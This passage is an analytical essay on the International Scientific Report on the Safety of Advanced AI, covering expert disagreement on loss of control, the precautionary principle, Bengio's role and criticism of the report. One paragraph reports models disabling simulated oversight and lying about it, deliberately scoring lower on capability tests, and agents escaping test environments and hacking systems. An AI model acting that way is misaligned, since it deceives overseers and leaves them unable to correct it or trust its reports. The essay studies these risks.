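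In the absence of research, the writers accepted expert opinion as a guide, but warned that it "cannot replace research". This is sensible, but they could have reported the opinions in more detail. In the same section they cited a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), but only on how soon advanced agents might arrive. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The section describes the risk or its likelihood as "highly contentious" three times. Including the survey's figures would not have settled the dispute, but it would have shown that the concern was common among researchers.

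In 2023, several hundred AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Interim Report also cautioned that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, so someone could have signed it because they feared AI-designed pathogens. Bengio, the report's Chair, was one of the signatories, so the caveat limited what readers could infer from his signature.

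They were less careful with a source on the sceptical side. They cited Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, among other work, to support the claim that there had been little progress toward the kind of AI that others feared. Marcus published the paper in 2018, five years before GPT-4, so it could not show how much progress there had been by 2024.

### Later evidence and the 2026 wording

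In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that current systems show "early signs of relevant capabilities", but not at levels that would allow loss of control.

They also reduce the three positions to two. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, and others consider them likely enough to merit attention because of their severity. This wording loses the distinction, which policymakers would ask about, between people who think loss of control is likely and those who think it is improbable but worth preparing for.

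The 2026 report explains the disagreement better. It says a loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts can now say which of these they doubt. For example, someone might expect very capable systems but think that developers will train them well, or expect badly behaved systems but think that companies will restrict their access to critical infrastructure.

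In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The objection about random goals applies less here because people had chosen the goal, but the instruction was an unusually strong push toward bad behavior. Other models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which makes it harder to check the claim that current systems are not capable enough to cause loss of control.

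The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025. Since then, AI companies have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An escape does not meet the report's definition of loss of control if the company can easily regain control, but it is a more serious warning than misbehavior inside a simulation.

Researchers are still working on how to estimate the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, includes loss-of-control risk assessment among its topics. Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat modeling and better estimates of uncertainty among the missing evidence. They write that researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether the behavior they see in today's systems would grow into a loss of control.

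## The role of societal choices and the dispute over balance

The interim report gives no probabilities for the harms it discusses, but it makes one firm claim about the future. According to the executive summary, very good and very bad outcomes are both possible, "but nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", because the decisions of societies and governments will determine it. The conclusion repeats this claim and lists the choices to be made: who develops AI, which problems they design it to solve, who benefits, which risks people run, and how much money goes into reducing those risks.

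### Why views on risk differ

The executive summary also says that experts often disagree about risks such as mass unemployment, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast AI will improve.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two experts agree that some kind of AI-enabled attack has a 50% chance of happening within ten years if nobody tries to prevent it. One expert thinks governments are 90% likely to introduce safeguards, and that the safeguards would be 90% likely to work. The other puts those figures at 30% and 50%. The first expert's overall estimate of the risk is then about 10% and the second's is over 40%, even though they agree about the technology.

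More research on AI models would not resolve the disagreement between these two, because they disagree about governments. The interim report could not help much either, because its executive summary rules out discussing policy interventions or how regulation might affect the speed of development. One of the main sources of disagreement was therefore outside the report's scope.

A low estimate that depends on safeguards is also no argument against introducing them, because a minister who relaxed on hearing "10%" would be removing the reason the estimate was low. The writing group could have prevented this confusion by reporting separately what experts expect if governments do nothing more and what they expect given the response they think likely. In a blog post of June 19, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) described the work as a study of the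 impact AI could have if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". The executive summary does not attach that condition to its scenarios.

The explanation is also incomplete. Part of the dispute over loss of control is about whether very capable AI systems would tend to seek power, which has nothing to do with politics or speed. One could count this as a question about how well safeguards work, since training a system to have harmless goals is a safeguard, but that category would then include most of the technical dispute.

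### What kind of claim it is

Hardly anyone would deny the claim about societal choices if it means only that policy will make some difference. The stronger claim, that decisions will determine the future, needs evidence, and the interim report's conclusion cites none. It also fits badly with the rest of the report. Earlier, the conclusion lists government decisions as only one of several things on which further risks depend, alongside the rate of progress, the technical methods used and the success of global coordination. The executive summary warns that regulation may not keep up with the technology and that competition may push companies to release products too quickly. A loss of control would also leave society with few choices.

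The claim makes more sense as a value judgement. Telling governments that the outcome depends on them makes them responsible for it, and implies that companies or the technology itself should not decide it. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it is not a research finding.

The report's statement about societal choices probably served mainly to unite the contributors. Someone who expects a disaster without strict rules can accept it, and so can someone who thinks ordinary regulation will be enough. Even a person who finds loss of control implausible can agree that governments will influence who benefits from AI. But a statement this broad doesn't help a minister decide which decisions matter most or how soon to make them.

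Later editions kept the idea but changed the wording. The law firm Wiggin quotes the January 2025 version: "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape AI's path. "Shape" is easier to defend than "determine". The new list also sensibly begins with developers, whom the 2024 wording did not name.

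### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that when a possible harm is serious, people should not wait for scientific certainty before protecting themselves. The interim report concludes that, because AI's impact is likely to be profound and progress might stay rapid, this principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks.

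This is hard to reconcile with the rule of policy neutrality. The introduction leaves policymakers to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" toward ambiguous risks, and the precautionary principle is an answer to that question. A government could accept every factual statement in the text and still reject the principle, perhaps because the benefits of AI are uncertain too and people also die when a medical advance is delayed.

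The passage recommends very little, since almost any government that takes AI seriously would pay for research and try to build consensus. But "addressing" a risk means more than studying it, and "urgent" is a judgement about priorities. The passage would have kept to the rule if it had said only that governments which accept the principle have reason to act now.

Bengio himself seems to regard the principle as a personal view. On June 28, 2024, six weeks after publication, Bengio (2024), in *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, a talk to a European research conference, set the report's conclusions beside his own. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.)

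| Presented as the report's conclusion | Presented as Bengio's own |
|---|---|
| The timeline is uncertain, and dangerous AI could come soon | Apply the precautionary principle, especially to large-scale misuse and loss of control; agree on risk thresholds and prepare response plans |
| Tests of AI's abilities are useful but can miss dangers, and no current method can guarantee safety | Invest massively in AI that is safe by design, with quantitative guarantees |
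| Competition between developers is a race to the bottom for safety | Seek international cooperation that countries can verify, partly through mechanisms built into hardware |

The precautionary principle appears only among the personal conclusions, although it was already in the published text. The Chair may have added his own view, but a member of the writing group could equally have proposed the sentence.

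His summary of the report also emphasizes the earlier forecasts. "Dangerous AI could be soon" is compatible with what the experts said, but some of them expected a slowdown.

### Bengio as Chair and as researcher

Bengio had publicly warned about the dangers of powerful AI before he became Chair, so readers had good reason to ask whether he was speaking as Chair or for himself.

As Chair, Bengio mostly talked about method. In his May 2024 foreword, he wrote that the team had tried to address disagreement "with intellectual honesty", and that dissecting the differences would encourage the research needed to "clear the fog". In his closing note, he said that discussing capabilities and risks in a balanced way had been "especially important" to him. He used the fog image again in a launch video, which the industry association techUK quotes in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific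 Report*.

In his June 19 blog post, Bengio lists among the report's main takeaways that people should use their "collective agency" as soon as possible, given the uncertain timeline to human-level AI. The report makes the point about agency, but the reason for hurrying is closer to his personal argument.

Bengio argued in a mid-2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system smarter than people would behave as its developers intend, and that the possible harms include human extinction. Anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should therefore have very strong evidence, and he thinks the arguments he has heard fall well short. He accepts that caution can delay benefits such as a cure for cancer, but would rather find that cure a bit later than risk everyone's death.

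This puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who could object that nobody can disprove every disaster people imagine. Bengio replies that the probability here is not tiny, and cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The interim report, which he chaired, gave no such figure.

Bengio also used the image of fog differently in his personal statements. As Chair, he used it to describe a lack of knowledge that research could clear. In the June talk, he described humanity as "sleepwalking towards potential catastrophe behind a fog".

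By February 2026, Bengio thought the evidence had changed. In an interview with Transformer at the launch of that year's report (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. He also said that AI was advancing much faster than the methods for managing its risks. Speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he said he did not know whether anyone would work out in time how to make AI follow human intentions.

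The 2026 report, which Yoshua Bengio also chaired, describes "a high degree of convergence" among its contributors on three core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current ways of managing risk are getting better but remain insufficient. The contributors still differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate.

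Russell and Narayanan both advised on this edition, so the agreement was not simply a result of the sceptics leaving. But the agreement is mainly about the present, and someone who expects progress to stall next year could accept all three findings. The remaining disagreements are close to those the interim report used to explain differing views in 2024.

### Whether the tone was too negative

Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland wrote both entries in the interim report's appendix of differing views. In one, he calls the report's general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledges that the text describes the future as open, but warns that the language could suggest a bleak outlook "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

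An obvious reply is that a safety report is supposed to be about dangers. The interim report's highlights begin with AI's potential for wellbeing, prosperity and scientific discovery, and its introduction adds education and medicine, but according to its executive summary, the report does not aim to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. When the full report came out, Seoighe similarly told Silicon Republic, in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), that its focus was "what can go wrong?"

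However, this reply doesn't address his objection, which was less about missing good news than about readers concluding that nothing would help. The report's scope probably contributed to that impression. The chapter on solutions covers technical methods, none of which provides strong assurance against harm. Laws, inspections and treaties, where readers would expect to see societal choices at work, are mostly absent. By the time readers learn that society can choose its future, they have read through a long list of dangers and a list of inadequate tools.

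Seoighe was right about this. A more cheerful tone would not have fixed it, but the writing group could have described how rules reduced the risks of an earlier technology, such as aviation, without recommending any rules for AI.

In the other entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess AI's effects on information, education and democratic processes, and cover regulatory approaches as well as technical ones. Seoighe also called the treatment of human rights assessments a "significant omission". The interim report does discuss harms that affect people's rights, such as biased hiring decisions and leaks of private data, but Seoighe wanted it to cover the procedure of checking a planned system for such harms before developers build and release it.

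Seoighe told Silicon Republic that the team had addressed Ireland's human rights concerns in later versions. He described himself as a conduit for Irish experts, so the entries may not have reflected only his own views. One of those experts, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, joined the core writing group for the full report.

The gain may have been partly temporary. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. It no longer covered bias, privacy and copyright as the 2025 edition had, and it left broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

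Bengio has rejected the idea that human rights and extreme risks compete for attention. In a mid-July interview with TIME (Pillay, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio*), he compared them to adapting to climate change and preventing it, and said that both were necessary. Governments can work on both, but a report with a deadline has less room, and the 2026 edition had to choose.

### Criticism of the report's design

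The most sustained outside criticism came from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group published that August after a workshop, though one of the 24 co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had also been in the interim report's writing group.

Pouget and colleagues praise the report as the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They then describe four limitations:

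- It covers only general-purpose AI, and so leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on society.
- It covers only risks, although many countries and companies care as much or more about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK alone set the procedures, including the Chair's final say.
- It relies on published sources, with no way to use secret or proprietary data or to hear from the public.

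They quote Seoighe's complaint about tone under the point about benefits, which is a slight misreading, since he was worried about fatalism.

Pouget and colleagues also explain why these limitations are hard to remove. A broader scope would attract countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it would slow the work and create more to argue about. It might also worry governments that want a strong focus on risk. Giving governments more influence over the text would not necessarily make it more balanced. They note that the IPCC has been accused of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

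They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with its member states, covering benefits as well as risks, while independent scientists would continue to write a narrow annual one on advanced AI. Something similar has since happened. A UN panel is now in place, and Bengio's 2026 report is deliberately narrower to complement it. This answers the complaint about balance better than adding a few pages on benefits to a safety report would have, as long as policymakers read both reports.

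### How others read it

Much of the press coverage led with the lack of agreement, as in Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. In the headline of *Will AI help or harm us?*, Global News also described a major international report as "unsure", which makes the future sound like a matter of chance. Landi (2024) also put the uncertainty first in *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, but mentioned that nothing was inevitable. Hemmadi (2024), *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, was an exception because its headline left out the disagreement.

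Others in the AI field reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One reader, who copied each section's key points to an online forum, thought the report was about as close to an expert consensus statement as anyone could expect at the time. Both readings have some basis, because experts agreed mostly about what AI could do in 2024 and disagreed mostly about what would come next.

The report's neutrality on policy left room for contributors and industry to emphasise different priorities. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, told Computer Weekly that much remained unclear, but that leaders should act on present harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, Okolo (2024), who had written about bias and underrepresented languages for the report, called for more participation from the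 Global South. The industry group techUK thought the report's discussion of scaling underlined the importance of continued investment in computing.

Very few published critics seem to have argued that the interim report overstated or understated extreme risks. Critics may have been waiting for the full version, which was due within months, and a text that attributes each position to "some experts" is hard to attack. Several likely critics were contributors. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who has often debated Bengio, was not among the 75, but he worked at Meta, and the report excluded input from companies. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that either side was satisfied.
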